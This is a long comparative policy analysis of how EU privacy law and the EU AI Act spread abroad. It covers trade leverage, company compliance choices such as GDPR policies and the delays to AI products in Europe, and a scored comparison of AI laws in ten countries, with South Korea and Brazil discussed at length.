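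Schwartz gives two other reasons for the spread of EU privacy law. People in many countries came to find its content attractive, and its form, a single statute covering both business and government, is easy to transplant. The EU chose that form to align its own members' laws, not with export in mind. Both reasons fit the textual evidence that many countries copied from their neighbours, which had no data embargo to threaten them with.

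### Why Japan changed more than Singapore

Japan and Singapore are both rich Asian economies with close ties to the EU, yet they borrowed very different amounts of EU privacy law. *The EU's Digital Footprint* (Zhang, 2025) examines their rules provision by provision and records when each country first adopted a feature of EU law.

| Country | First period | Second period | Third period |
|---|---|---|---|
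| Japan | 3 features by 2005 | 12 by 2016 | 2 by 2022 |
| Singapore | 4 features by 2002 | 3 by 2013 | 2 by 2022 |

Zhang attributes Japan's changes mainly to socialisation, which means absorbing another party's norms through long contact with it. Japan joined the OECD in 1964 and helped draft its 1980 privacy guidelines. Masao Horibe, one of the experts who worked on them, later played a central part in drafting Japan's privacy law and chaired its regulator. From 1991, Japan and the EU also held regular talks on trade, technology and regulation.

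Zhang finds that the main mechanism in Singapore was competition, or adopting a rule to avoid falling behind a rival. Hong Kong had passed a privacy law in 1996, and Singapore wanted to be the region's hub for electronic commerce. In 2002 a government advisory committee complained that the country's existing code did not account for the EU's restrictions on data transfers, which could put Singaporean businesses at a disadvantage. Singapore adopted only the European features that helped with trade. It has no EU adequacy decision, but it is the EU's largest trading partner in Southeast Asia.

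The dates support Zhang's view that bargaining was not the only influence in Japan, since 15 of the 17 features were in place before the adequacy talks began. Zhang's labels are harder to accept. Part of the evidence for socialisation is the negotiation of a trade agreement, which could just as well count as an incentive, and Zhang notes that Japan set up its regulator partly to meet the EU's adequacy criteria. Singapore's fear of losing business under EU transfer rules also looks a lot like a response to trade leverage, although the EU made no specific threat. In both countries, the prospect of easier or harder trade seems to have had an effect well before any negotiations began.

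### Convention 108 as a stepping stone

Countries can also move towards EU standards by treaty. The Council of Europe, which is separate from the EU and has more members, opened its data protection treaty, Convention 108, in 1981. Countries outside Europe may join the convention. Under the GDPR, the Commission must consider a country's international commitments when it assesses whether that country's data protection is adequate, and the preamble specifically mentions Convention 108.

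The order of events in Latin America makes joining the convention look less like a step toward adequacy. Argentina received its adequacy decision in 2003 and joined in 2019, while Uruguay received its decision in 2012 and joined in 2013. Mexico joined in 2018 and has no adequacy decision. Japan and New Zealand obtained adequacy without joining. The 2025 manuscript also did not find a significant link between membership and digital trade.

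The convention has probably had more influence as a source of ideas. According to Zhang, Japanese officials referred to it when drafting their 2003 privacy act. It contained several of the principles that the EU later put into its directive, and a country that has already written those principles into law has less to change if it later applies for adequacy.

Countries whose data protection the EU deems adequate can also adopt its judgements about others. IAPP's *Uruguay hands out adequacy decisions* reports that Uruguay's regulator recognised South Korea, and American companies in the current EU–US scheme, after noting that the Commission had done so. Argentina, by contrast, has pledged to recognise the United States as adequate under Argentine law as part of a deal with Washington, CADE reports.

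### EU-style rules within Africa

No African country was on the adequacy list when Brazil joined it in January 2026. Yet the number of African countries with a comprehensive privacy law grew from 7 in 2010 to 36 in 2023, and most of these laws resemble the GDPR. *The Brussels effect in Africa*, by Ferracane, González Ugarte and van der Marel, uses a gravity model to test whether such rules help 54 African countries trade with one another.

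One study found that when two countries both had EU-style conditions on data transfers, they traded about 6–8% less in digital services, relative to other services, than pairs with different transfer rules. Pairs in which both countries let data flow freely traded about 11% more. Having comprehensive privacy laws on both sides was also associated with less trade. Pairs of low-income countries and pairs with different income levels accounted for most of that association, perhaps because companies in poor countries find compliance harder to afford. The version of the study published in 2025 estimates that open data flows across the continent would increase digital services trade by 10.3%, or around $125 million.

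That is only about $2.3 million per country, and even the percentages are uncertain. Many African trade figures are missing, so statisticians fill the gaps with estimates, some of which themselves come from gravity models. The study also covers only trade within Africa, so it doesn't show whether the same laws help with sales to Europe. Still, it gives little support to the idea that African governments copied the EU for economic gain. Without an adequacy decision, their companies bear the costs of a European-style law at home and still need contracts or consent to receive European data.

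### Drug test data and coercion

Trade leverage has worked much more directly on "regulatory data protection", a pharmaceutical rule unrelated to personal data. Pharmaceutical companies submit clinical trial results to regulators to show that a drug is safe and effective. Regulatory data protection stops makers of cheaper generic versions from relying on those results for a period, so they enter the market later and prices stay higher.

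Only 14 highly developed countries had regulatory data protection before 1990. *International Coercion and the Diffusion of Regulatory Data Protection* (Michael, 2016) reports that another 60 had since adopted it. Many of those 60 had no pharmaceutical industry, so the higher medicine prices they accepted benefited foreign companies.

Michael used event history analysis to find out why. This method tracks each country year by year until it adopts the rule, to estimate which circumstances make adoption in a given year more likely. In an invented example, countries without a US trade agreement adopt the rule in 2 of every 100 years observed, and countries that have just signed one adopt it in 20 of every 100, so signing is associated with a tenfold increase in the chance of adoption. The actual analysis also controls for political and economic differences between countries.

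Michael found that adoption was strongly linked to signing a trade agreement with the United States and to applying to join the EU. EU applicants adopted the rule on average four years before they became members. He found no support for learning, mimicry (close to emulation) or the influence of international organisations as explanations. Leaked American diplomatic cables show governments opposing the rule in negotiations and then giving in, and EU accession papers show applicants trying to delay it. This evidence makes it unlikely that the correlation arose simply because countries friendly to drug companies also like trade agreements.

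This is nearly the opposite of the privacy findings, in which countries copied neighbours quickly and the EU compromised with its partners. Different methods probably explain part of the difference. Michael looked at the timing of adoption, while McNicholas and Crum looked at the wording of laws, which can't show whether anyone applied pressure. Schwartz also chose two partners strong enough to bargain, whereas Michael describes weaker countries facing the United States or the EU.

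But the two rules differ in ways that should affect how they spread. A privacy law gives a government's own citizens something many of them want, so a government may pass one without outside pressure. Most countries had little reason to want regulatory data protection for drugs for its own sake. American negotiators could make the drug rule a condition of a trade agreement, whereas the EU has never promised adequacy to every country that passes a law like the GDPR. Leverage seems to matter most when the governments that must adopt a rule don't want it and the powerful side offers a large benefit in return for meeting a specific demand.

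### What the AI Act offers other governments

The EU AI Act has no equivalent of the adequacy decision. The GDPR restricts the flow of data to other countries, and the Commission can lift that restriction for a country whose law is good enough. But the AI Act's duties don't depend on the law in a company's home country. If Malaysia copied the Act word for word, the Kuala Lumpur firm with the CV-sorting tool would still have to assess and document the tool under EU law and appoint a representative in the EU, though its staff would have had useful practice from complying with the Malaysian law.

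The Act contains one small exception that resembles adequacy, but it does not apply to companies. It exempts foreign public authorities that use AI in police and judicial cooperation with the EU, provided their country has adequate safeguards for fundamental rights.

The EU AI Act comes closest to offering a trade reward in Article 39, on foreign conformity assessment bodies. Before a high-risk system is sold, it must pass a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements. In some cases an independent organisation, called a notified body, must do the assessment. Article 39 allows organisations in a non-EU country to do this work if the EU has an agreement with that country and they meet the Act's standards for notified bodies or ensure an equivalent level of compliance. Under the preamble, the Commission should pursue such agreements. Under such an agreement, a Japanese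 manufacturer could have its system checked in Japan, in Japanese, instead of hiring a European organisation.

| | Adequacy decision | Agreement under Article 39 |
|---|---|---|
| What the EU accepts | The country's privacy law and how it works in practice | The competence of the country's testing organisations |
| Rules the company must meet | Mainly those of its own country | The EU AI Act |
| Who benefits | Nearly any company that receives personal data from the EU | Makers of high-risk systems that need an outside check |
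| Does the country need a similar law? | Usually, though not in the American case | No |

The benefit is narrow even for companies that sell high-risk AI. For most of the listed uses, including hiring and credit, the maker does the assessment itself. Outside checks are mainly for some biometric systems and for AI in products that already need them, such as many medical devices. An agreement would also save companies little until the postponed high-risk duties apply, in December 2027 for listed uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

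The EU could later attach conditions on AI to its trade agreements. Its agreement with Switzerland on product testing depends, for many products, on Swiss rules being equivalent to its own. In 2021, during a wider dispute, the EU declined to update the part on medical devices, and Swiss manufacturers lost their easy access to the EU market. An AI chapter on the same terms would give Switzerland a reason to match the AI Act. The incentive would be much weaker for a country like Malaysia, which has no comparable agreement and far less trade in such products.

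Adequacy gives the EU a little leverage over other countries' AI rules, because EU regulators' guidance on assessing a country's privacy law covers decisions made solely by automated means. A government that wants adequacy may therefore need a rule on decisions such as fully automated loan refusals. It wouldn't need to ban particular AI systems or impose duties on developers of general-purpose models.

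Membership is the strongest reward the EU can offer. Countries that join must adopt EU law, which now includes the AI Act, so candidates such as Serbia and Moldova have a reason to copy it whatever they think of its merits. If they behave like the applicants in Michael's study, they will delay as long as they can and adopt it a few years before joining. Governments with no prospect of membership may still copy the Act because they admire it or because their companies already follow it, but the trade rewards the EU now offers are too small to explain much copying. The United States can use the other route Michael found, a condition in a trade agreement, which can also require a partner not to regulate.

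## Whether companies apply the strictest rules everywhere

The EU AI Act could spread even without a trade reward, if companies build their products to its rules and sell the same products everywhere. This is called the market access effect. An older name is the "California Effect", after the belief that carmakers built all their American cars to California's emission standards because making a second version would have cost more.

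Bradford sets five conditions for this kind of influence, which Mahieu, Asghari and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring the Brussels Effect through Access Requests*, explain roughly as follows:

1. **Market size.** Companies would lose more by leaving the market than by adapting to its rules.
2. **Regulatory capacity.** Officials have the expertise to write the rules and the legal authority to enforce them.
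3. **Strict standards.** The jurisdiction prefers strict rules and is willing to enforce them, so companies expect breaking them to be expensive.
4. **Inelastic targets.** The rules apply to something that can't move away. A developer can put its servers anywhere, but its German customers stay in Germany.
5. **Non-divisibility.** Making different versions for different markets is expensive.

The AI Act clearly meets the fourth condition, because it applies to any company that sells AI systems in the EU. The EU market is also large, accounting for at least 15% of world spending on AI according to a 2022 estimate. Enforcement is less certain, since the duties for high-risk systems have been postponed and no regulator has yet applied them. The fifth condition is the hardest to judge because it can hold for some duties in a law but not others.

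### One version or two

A company that stays in the EU market has to build a product that meets EU rules, and then decide what to sell everywhere else. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, by Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung, treats this as a comparison of profits. In simplified form, selling the strict version everywhere pays if:

(extra running cost per customer × customers outside the EU) + profit lost because some of them dislike the strict version < cost of keeping a second version

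Suppose the Kuala Lumpur firm with the CV-sorting tool has built a version for its German customers. That version costs €60 more per customer each year because the firm stores extra records and pays staff to check samples of the results. Maintaining a second, laxer version would cost €150,000 a year if it needed a separately trained model, or €6,000 if the firm could switch off the extra features outside the EU. For now, assume that no customers leave.

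| Yearly cost outside the EU | 1,000 customers | 5,000 customers |
|---|---|---|
| Strict version for everyone | €60,000 | €300,000 |
| Laxer version with its own model | €150,000 | €150,000 |
| Same product with features switched off | €6,000 | €6,000 |

The table leaves out the cost of developing the EU version because the firm pays it either way. If a laxer version needs its own model, selling only the strict version is cheaper for firms with up to 2,500 customers outside the EU. The limit falls to 100 if a switch is enough. Companies with large sales outside the EU should therefore be more likely to keep two versions, since they can spread the fixed cost over more customers.

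Customers' preferences can change which option is more profitable. With 5,000 customers and a separate model, selling the strict version everywhere costs the firm €150,000 more than keeping two versions. The firm would recover that money if EU compliance attracted 375 new customers who each brought in €400 of profit, but it would lose more if the extra checks slowed the tool and drove customers away.

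Compliance costs are uncertain. The European Commission estimated that complying with the draft AI Act would add 6–10% to investment in developing a high-risk system, while a study it had commissioned put the figure as high as 17%. Companies would pay much of this only once, which makes it more attractive to offer a single version worldwide.

### What American websites promised after the GDPR

Privacy law is a good test of the theory, because many American websites had to follow the GDPR for their European visitors but not for their American ones. For *Cost-Based California Effects* (2022), Frankenreiter collected the privacy policies of 693 websites every week from November 2017 to October 2019. The GDPR began to apply in May 2018, about six months into that period.

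Google and Facebook rewrote more than three-quarters of their policies and applied the new ones worldwide. Only 18% of the 357 US sites in the sample changed their policies as much, and 37%, including Amazon's US site, added no new text between April and July 2018.

New text in a privacy policy doesn't necessarily give anyone new rights, so coders also read the policies of 150 US sites. They checked each policy for nine GDPR requirements, seven on customers' rights (such as having data deleted) and two on the legal grounds for collecting data. In October 2018, 52 of the sites promised most of the nine to EU customers, but only 10 did so for US customers. The average site promised 2.98 of the nine to EU customers and 1.23 to US customers.

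An earlier draft of *The Missing “California Effect” in Data Privacy Law* reports that about three-quarters of the 70 US sites that strengthened their privacy policies treated Europeans better than Americans. The difference could be as small as one sentence. In April 2018, Airbnb's US policy told users they could ask the company to erase their personal information. By January 2019, it offered full deletion only "in certain jurisdictions".

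Frankenreiter then examined why the remaining sites had treated everyone alike. If they wanted to avoid the cost of two versions, sites with many European visitors should have been the most likely to treat everyone alike, and very large sites the least likely. But the share of European visitors made no clear difference, and larger sites were more likely to treat everyone alike. In the statistical model, an online shop with 22 million monthly visits has a 23.5% chance of treating everyone alike, compared with 40.2% for one with 113 million. The chance for a dating site with 22 million visits is 80.6%, probably because its customers care a lot about discretion. The largest companies may also have hoped to persuade American politicians that a new privacy law was unnecessary.

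These percentages are rough because they come from only 70 sites. But the pattern is the opposite of what the cost theory predicts, which suggests that many companies can treat customers differently by country without much expense.

The evidence for the Brussels Effect looks stronger if one counts users instead of companies. ProMarket, summarising the research, calls Google's and Facebook's worldwide policies "outliers, not the norm". But four of the five biggest online services chose to apply GDPR-style policies globally, so these outliers had a very large share of the users. This matters for AI, where a few companies supply most of the leading models. Protection that depends on a few companies' choices is also fragile, because a company that could cheaply keep two versions of its policy can change its mind, as Airbnb did.

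A 2019 Princeton thesis by Jeremy Colvin, cited by Siegmann and Anderljung, is more favourable to the theory. It found that 58% of popular websites offered Americans both a right to delete their data and a right to take it to another service. But granting two rights is easier than granting most of nine, so this result doesn't contradict Frankenreiter's.

### What companies did when people asked for their data

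A company can limit a promise to Europeans by adding a few words to its policy, but answering requests for personal data takes trained staff and working systems. Mahieu and colleagues therefore tested whether the GDPR had changed how companies treated people in Canada, where the relevant federal law had stayed the same.

Nine participants in Canada and eight in the EU sent 80 requests for their personal data to airlines and social media companies in April and May 2018, just before the GDPR began to apply. They all used the same letter, which also asked where the data came from, why the company used it, who else received it and how long the company would keep it. Participants sent a reminder if they had no answer within a month, and asked for clarification if the answer was incomplete. The researchers then compared the responses with those from studies in 2013, using a statistical model to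 estimate differences by year, jurisdiction and industry.

Mahieu and colleagues found that companies had become better at complying with requests from Canadians as well as Europeans. They think the main reason was the threat of large fines. Until 2016, for example, the Dutch regulator could fine companies at most €4,500, and couldn't fine them at all for ignoring a request. The GDPR allows fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Canada's privacy commissioner still couldn't fine companies for ignoring requests.

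This is weaker evidence than Frankenreiter's. The participants were mainly the researchers, their colleagues and acquaintances, and companies could have had other reasons to improve between 2013 and 2018. Canadians also had a legal right to see their data before the GDPR, whereas most of the Americans in Frankenreiter's study had no equivalent of the GDPR's rights. The companies may simply have become better at obeying Canadian law once they had built a system for Europe. If so, EU enforcement could help countries with similar laws and weak regulators but do little for countries without such laws.

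*Global Web, Local Privacy?* compared 420 globally popular sites across ten countries. About 310 of them showed a cookie banner in Germany, and 68 showed one only in Germany and Spain. Only 119 sites (28% of the 420) showed a banner in all ten countries, which is fewer than two in five of those that showed one in Germany.

Even the same banner can protect visitors differently depending on where they are. On a smaller sample of 36 sites, visitors in Germany who ignored the banner had 48.5% fewer connections to trackers than those who consented, compared with 21.1% fewer in California. The paper describes EU law as mainly a "Brussels shield", which protects people in Europe but does little for anyone else.

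### Predictions for the AI Act

Siegmann and Anderljung made their predictions in August 2022, when the AI Act was still a draft. They expected companies to apply some of its rules abroad, but not others:

| Rule or type of system | Would companies apply it outside the EU? | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| AI in medical devices, machinery and other products with existing safety rules | Likely | Whether the Act adds new requirements |
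| AI for hiring and managing workers | Plausible | Whether customers see EU compliance as a sign of quality, and how regional the industry is |
| Biometric identification and legal software | Perhaps | Whether EU requirements become the accepted standard |
| AI in credit, education, infrastructure and policing | Unlikely | Whether these mostly regional markets become global |
| General-purpose models | Likely for some | Whether compliance requires changes early in development |
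| Telling users that they are dealing with AI | Likely for some, but a weak effect | Whether users see the notice as a sign of quality |
| Ban on manipulative systems | Perhaps | Whether it forces companies to redesign recommendation algorithms |
| Bans on social scoring and live facial recognition by police | Unlikely | Whether the bans damage the reputation of such products elsewhere |

They also estimated that high-risk systems would make up 5–15% of the EU's AI market. If the EU has 15% of the world market, its high-risk systems account for about 1–2% of world AI spending. That is enough to influence a company that specialises in medical AI, but not to change how most AI products work.

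Two months earlier, Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact* had reached a similar conclusion about physical products. A manufacturer that makes robotic arms on one production line saves money by making them all to the same standard. Foreign companies and governments also help to write those standards. For software, the paper distinguished between shared platforms and local systems. LinkedIn's algorithms learn from a worldwide network of users, so changing them for Europe alone would be hard. A supplier that builds a separate CV-screening model for each employer could follow the EU's rules only for its European clients.

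The two forecasts differ most on chatbots. Brookings expected most websites to tell users everywhere that they were talking to a machine, because the notice is trivial to add. But companies can also easily show it only in Europe, as many do with cookie banners. A chatbot notice may still spread further than the banners have, because it doesn't reduce a company's advertising revenue as refused cookies do.

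### Duties that attach to the model itself

Siegmann and Anderljung use the term "early forking" for splitting a product into two versions early in development. This is expensive because the company has to repeat every later step for the second version.

Training is usually the most expensive stage of developing a large language model. The developer then adjusts the model's behaviour, tests it and builds it into products with filters, notices and other features. At this last stage, a company can add a notice or remove a banned feature, such as one that guesses employees' emotions, in one country only. Record-keeping and human review are also fairly easy to limit to one country, because they happen each time a customer uses the system.

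Training is much harder to vary by jurisdiction. If a developer leaves a newspaper's articles out of the training data to comply with EU copyright law, the model lacks those articles wherever people use it. Training a second model for the rest of the world would rarely be worth the expense. Testing and documentation also apply to the model as a whole, so a developer that has tested a model for European regulators doesn't need to test it again for Brazil.

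Even so, Brazilians may get less protection than Europeans. The developer may give its test results only to European officials, and it can respond to a problem by adding a filter only in Europe. People elsewhere benefit most when the developer fixes the model itself or publishes its findings.

A rule can fail to spread even if it is hard to divide. *A California Effect For Artificial Intelligence* (Josephson, 2024) estimates about an 80% chance that Californian privacy rules for training data would spread through companies, but only about a 20% chance for rules based on the computing power used in training. A developer may be able to avoid the computing power rules by training elsewhere, in which case they would not meet Bradford's fourth condition. The EU largely avoids this problem because its duties for general-purpose models apply to any model sold in the EU, wherever the developer trained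 it.

### Who signed the EU's code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, is the clearest case of large developers accepting duties of this kind. The code is voluntary. Its chapters on transparency and copyright cover all such models, while its third chapter, on safety and security, covers only the most powerful. Developers that sign commit to particular steps, such as not collecting content from websites that use machine-readable signals to refuse it. In return, they get a recognised way to show that they comply with the AI Act.

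Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the companies that signed the code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show compliance with the Act's transparency and copyright duties another way. Meta declined to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (Okoro and Radeljić, 2026) points out that Meta must still follow the law, because the code is only one way to comply.

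Hajdari reports in the Euronews article *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* that American companies followed parts of the code to keep their access to the European market, which fits Bradford's theory. But companies that sign the code make promises about the models they sell in the EU, and those promises affect other countries only because companies usually sell the same models there. Several signatories, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had also published their own safety frameworks before the code existed, so part of what it requires was already company practice and can't be attributed entirely to the EU.

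### AI products delayed, altered or withheld in Europe

Companies sometimes avoid both of the choices in the cost example and don't offer the product in the EU, at least for a while:

- Google opened its chatbot Bard to users in about 180 countries and territories in May 2023, but left out the EU. It launched there in July, after discussions with Ireland's data protection regulator.
- Apple announced in June 2024 that it would delay its Apple Intelligence features in the EU because of the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms. They reached European iPhones in the spring of 2025, about five months after American ones.
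- Meta brought its AI assistant to the EU in March 2025, well after its American launch, and at first offered only text chat.
- Meta's licences for the image-reading models in its Llama 3.2 and Llama 4 families, released in 2024 and 2025, didn't allow people or companies based in the EU to use the models directly.

The AI Act wasn't the main stated reason for most of these decisions. Google's delay and much of Meta's were over data protection, and Apple's was over competition law. The companies' explanations also call for some caution, because blaming regulation can excuse a late product and put pressure on lawmakers.

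The consumer products eventually arrived in Europe, which suggests that the European market was too valuable to give up. If a smaller country such as Malaysia passed equally demanding rules, a developer might not release its products there, because it would lose far less revenue. Small countries therefore have a reason to copy rules that large companies already follow in Europe, and to be careful about adding new ones.

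A company responding to one regulator can change some features locally and others more widely. The Italian data protection regulator blocked ChatGPT in March 2023, and OpenAI restored it at the end of April. OpenAI added an age check for new users in Italy, gave people across Europe a form to object to the use of their data in training, and let users everywhere turn off their chat history, which kept those conversations out of training.

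### How many companies mention the AI Act

The broadest data on companies' response to the AI Act come from the Thomson Reuters Foundation, which examined disclosures from 2,973 companies worldwide. Its main result, published in July 2026, was that 47% of the companies citing the Act were headquartered outside the EU. The Foundation described this as evidence of a Brussels Effect that is visible but "not yet broad-based".

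That percentage applies to a small part of the sample. Only 13% of the companies (about 386) had a formal AI governance framework. Of those, 53% (about 205) cited the Act, and 47% of that group (about 96) were based outside the EU. Non-EU companies that cited the Act therefore make up about 3% of the sample. About 35% of them (roughly 34) are American, and more than half of those American companies are in information technology.

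Hajdari describes the non-EU companies as having no legal obligation to follow the Act, but some of them must have one because of the Act's extraterritorial scope. When those companies cite the Act, it may show only that they are aware of it. The article also gives August 2026 as the start of the high-risk duties, which the EU has since postponed. Some companies may have prepared for the earlier date and then slowed down.

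A mention is also weak evidence of what a company does. Only 12.4% of companies in the sample have a policy that requires a person to review individual AI decisions, although human oversight is one of the Act's main requirements for high-risk systems. To show a market access effect, researchers would need to find companies that apply such a requirement to customers outside the EU and that would not have done so without the Act.

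Contracts may extend the Act's requirements further than public disclosures show. A European bank that buys credit scores from a company in Lagos may ask for evidence about data quality, testing and human oversight, even if it is unclear whether the Act applies directly to the company. Okoro and Radeljić expect such demands to appear in procurement questionnaires, audit clauses and supplier agreements. They base this on legal documents and hypothetical cases in South Africa, Nigeria, Kenya and Egypt, so their study doesn't establish how common these clauses are. They also treat the high-risk duties as already in force, which probably makes the pressure on suppliers look more immediate than it is.

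Company practice could also eventually affect foreign law. A multinational that has paid to meet EU rules has a reason to lobby for the same rules at home, so that its local competitors have to pay too. Siegmann and Anderljung say this is common with American and Californian regulation, but found that researchers had demonstrated it for only one EU measure, a voluntary environmental management scheme. So governments that have borrowed from the AI Act probably did so for reasons other than pressure from companies that already comply with it.

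## What AI laws outside the EU have taken from the EU AI Act

Some governments are adopting the EU AI Act because their relationship with the EU requires it. Norway is not an EU member, but it belongs to the European Economic Area, whose members take part in the EU's single market and adopt most of the laws that govern it. CEPA reports that Norway is incorporating the Act into its own legislation. Candidates for EU membership must do the same before they join. These cases are not good evidence that the Act appeals to governments that can refuse it.

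Switzerland, like Norway, is rich and does much of its trade with the EU, but it can refuse the EU AI Act because it is outside the EEA. According to CEPA, the Swiss government has decided against copying the Act and will make targeted changes to existing laws, in line with the Council of Europe's AI convention. Swiss officials want their rules to be compatible with the EU's so that Swiss companies don't suffer, but they are wary of adding EU-style requirements at home. This is only one pair of countries, but it suggests that Norway is adopting the Act more because it is legally obliged to than because it is close to the European market.

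The Inter-Parliamentary Union's *Parliamentary actions on AI policy* (2025), a regularly updated survey of national parliaments, lists Morocco, Peru and Türkiye as countries whose legislation the Act has influenced. Morocco and Peru have no prospect of EU membership. Türkiye has been a candidate since 1999, but its accession talks stalled years ago, so its interest in the Act could come from obligation or choice.

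### Ten laws and bills compared

The table below scores ten countries, all of which were free to choose their own rules, against the five EU marker provisions. "Partly" means a law has a recognisably similar feature with much less force or detail. The strict count includes only full matches, and the generous count adds partial ones.

| Country | Law or bill and its latest reported stage | Cross-sector statute | List of banned uses | Duties before sale | General-purpose models | Fines tied to turnover | Strict / generous count |
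|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026 | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | No | 1 / 3 |
| Japan | AI Promotion Act, fully in force since September 2025 | Partly | No | No | No | No | 0 / 1 |
| Vietnam | Law on Artificial Intelligence, in force since March 2026 | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | No | 2 / 3 |
| Kazakhstan | Law on Artificial Intelligence, in force since January 2026 | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | No | 2 / 3 |
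| Taiwan | AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026 | Partly | No | No | No | No | 0 / 1 |
| Peru | Law of 2023, with a detailed regulation from 2025 | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | No | 2 / 3 |
| Brazil | Bill 2338, in the Chamber of Deputies in November 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 5 / 5 |
| Chile | AI Regulation Bill, in the Senate in May 2026 | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | No | 2 / 3 |
| Colombia | Bill 025, in the House of Representatives in August 2026 | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | No | 1 / 3 |
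| Canada | Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, a bill that died in January 2025 | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | 2 / 4 |

Several of these scores are debatable. Japan's and Taiwan's laws cover every sector, but they mostly set out what the government should promote and contain no fines, so they count as only partial matches for the EU's statute. Vietnam's requirement for a conformity assessment before a high-risk system goes into use is a clear match. Its list of forbidden acts is a looser match because it combines manipulative AI with the use of AI to break other laws. Peru treats AI in hiring and dismissal as high-risk and requires human oversight, record-keeping and transparency about the algorithm, according to the International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence*.

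The six laws in force average 1.2 of the five markers on the strict count and 2.3 on the generous one. The four bills average 2.5 and 3.8, though Brazil's accounts for much of the difference. None of the six laws ties fines to turnover, and only South Korea's has anything like the EU's separate duties for general-purpose models.

The gap between laws and bills has two plausible explanations. Legislatures may remove the more demanding European provisions before they vote, as Brazil's Senate did with some of them. Or governments that want little regulation may pass laws sooner because their bills contain less to argue about, which seems to fit Japan and Taiwan better.

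Looking only at these ten countries also makes borrowing seem more common than it is, because each has at least drafted a general AI law. The Inter-Parliamentary Union has recorded action on AI by parliaments in 68 countries, but much of it consists of inquiries, hearings and bills on single problems. Narrow laws seem easier to pass. In 2025 Colombia increased the penalties for identity fraud committed with AI, and Chile did the same for psychological violence against women committed with technologies such as deepfakes. Both countries' general AI bills are still pending.

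### South Korea's "high-impact" systems

South Korea passed its AI Basic Act in December 2024, four months after the EU Act came into force. The Korean law imposes extra duties on "high-impact" AI, which covers sensitive uses such as health care, hiring and loan decisions. The list is similar to the EU's list of high-risk uses.

South Korea's duties are lighter than the EU's. CEPA reports that developers file a risk review with the Ministry of Science and ICT and can seek outside certification. They don't have to hire an independent auditor or compile a long technical file. Most enforcement comes after a system is on the market, when officials can order changes or impose a fine of up to ₩30 million (about €21,000). The EU can fine a company up to €15 million, about 700 times as much, or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaching its high-risk duties. The Korean government also promised companies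 a grace period of at least a year before the first fines.

The lack of a compulsory outside audit is a smaller difference than CEPA suggests. As Almada and Radu explain in *The Brussels Side-Effect* (2024), companies usually check their own high-risk systems under the EU Act too. The more important differences are that the EU requires detailed documentation before sale, bans some uses and threatens fines big enough to matter to a large company.

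South Korea also imposes safety duties on developers of models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk at a tenth of that amount. South Korea's threshold matches the reporting threshold in a 2023 American executive order, which President Trump has since revoked, and the threshold in California's frontier law. South Korea could therefore have taken the idea of special duties for the largest models from Europe, the United States or both, but it seems to have taken the number from the United States.

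South Korea took the EU's way of sorting AI by its uses, but combined it with an industrial policy that leaves most developers much freer than they would be in Europe. According to CEPA, the Korean law comes with tax breaks and research funds meant to build up national AI companies. In August 2026 the government also adopted AI ethics principles (Buza and Vaithyanathan 2026, *Global Digital Policy Roundup*).

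### Brazil's Bill 2338

Brazil's bill is the closest of the ten to the EU Act, and its drafters left the best record of their work. The law firm Covington's *Key Votes Expected on Brazil's Artificial Intelligence Legal Framework* (2024), published the day before the Senate vote, describes the bill as modelled on the EU Act. A committee of jurists spent a year on the first draft, which Senator Rodrigo Pacheco introduced in 2023.

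In May 2024 Brazil's data protection authority, ANPD (2024), noticed that the AI bill's definition of an AI system didn't mention systems that generate content. It proposed adding the word "content" because both the OECD's updated definition and the EU AI Act's had it. The word appears in the later version that the bill's rapporteur, Senator Eduardo Gomes, set out in his report to the committee, *Complementação de Voto*. This is unusually direct evidence of borrowing, though not from the EU alone, since the EU's definition closely follows the OECD's.

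The bill would ban AI that manipulates people into harming themselves or others, exploits vulnerable groups, or predicts who will commit crimes from their personality or past behaviour. It would also stop public authorities from using AI to give people a general social score that unfairly restricts their access to services. It would ban live facial recognition in public places except for listed purposes, such as finding missing people and investigating serious crimes with a judge's permission. Most of these bans have a close equivalent in the EU Act.

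The Senate committee weakened the text considerably before approving it on December 5, 2024. Zanatta and Rielli trace the changes in *The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil* (2024), written for Data Privacy Brasil, a research organisation that contributed to the first draft and campaigned for the bill. DataGuidance, a legal information service, counts seven versions of the committee's report.

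| Subject | Earlier text | Text that the committee approved |
|---|---|---|
| First assessment of a system's risk | Compulsory | Compulsory for generative and general-purpose AI, but otherwise only good practice |
| Algorithms of social media and other internet services | High-risk | Not on the high-risk list |
| Release of generative AI | Developers had to identify and reduce foreseeable risks first | No such duty |
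| Threats to democracy and reliable information | A reason to add new uses to the high-risk list | No longer a reason |
| Workers | Rules on mass layoffs and a role in impact assessments | Guidelines for public authorities to develop |
| Enforcement | One central authority | ANPD coordinates the existing sector regulators |

The committee made some of these changes very late. In the report before the final one, Gomes refused to drop threats to democracy and reliable information from the grounds for adding high-risk uses, arguing that the United Nations and the G20 had already endorsed the idea. By December 5 it had been deleted, and Gomes justified this as a way to protect free expression. Industry influenced other changes. For example, the National Confederation of Industry had asked for the rules protecting workers to be removed.

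One of the committee's deletions made Brazil's text more like the EU Act: it took social media recommendation systems off the high-risk list. *The road to regulation of artificial intelligence* points out that the EU Act doesn't treat these systems as high-risk because another EU law, the Digital Services Act, deals with the risks of large platforms. Brazil's own bill on platforms had stalled, so the deletion left a gap that the EU had already filled.

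The remaining requirements are still demanding. Before a high-risk system goes on the market, its developer or user must assess its effect on fundamental rights. People affected by the system can ask for an explanation, contest a decision and have a person review it. Gomes's text allows fines of up to R$50 million per violation or, for companies, 2% of the group's revenue in Brazil. The EU calculates its percentage on worldwide turnover, so a foreign developer with few Brazilian customers would risk a much smaller fine in Brazil.

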